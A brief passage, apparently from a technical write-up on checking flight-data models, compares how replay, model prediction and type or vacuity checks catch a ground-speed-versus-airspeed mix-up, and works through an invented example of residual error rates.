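| Ground speed used as airspeed | Caught, if there is wind and the log has both speeds | Missed, if the model predicts ground speed correctly | Missed |

Vacuity checks also cover part of the first row, but not the others. In the invented example, if replay caught 90% of the mismatches that the type check missed, the chance of at least one error among the 20 variables would fall from 58% to about 8.5%.
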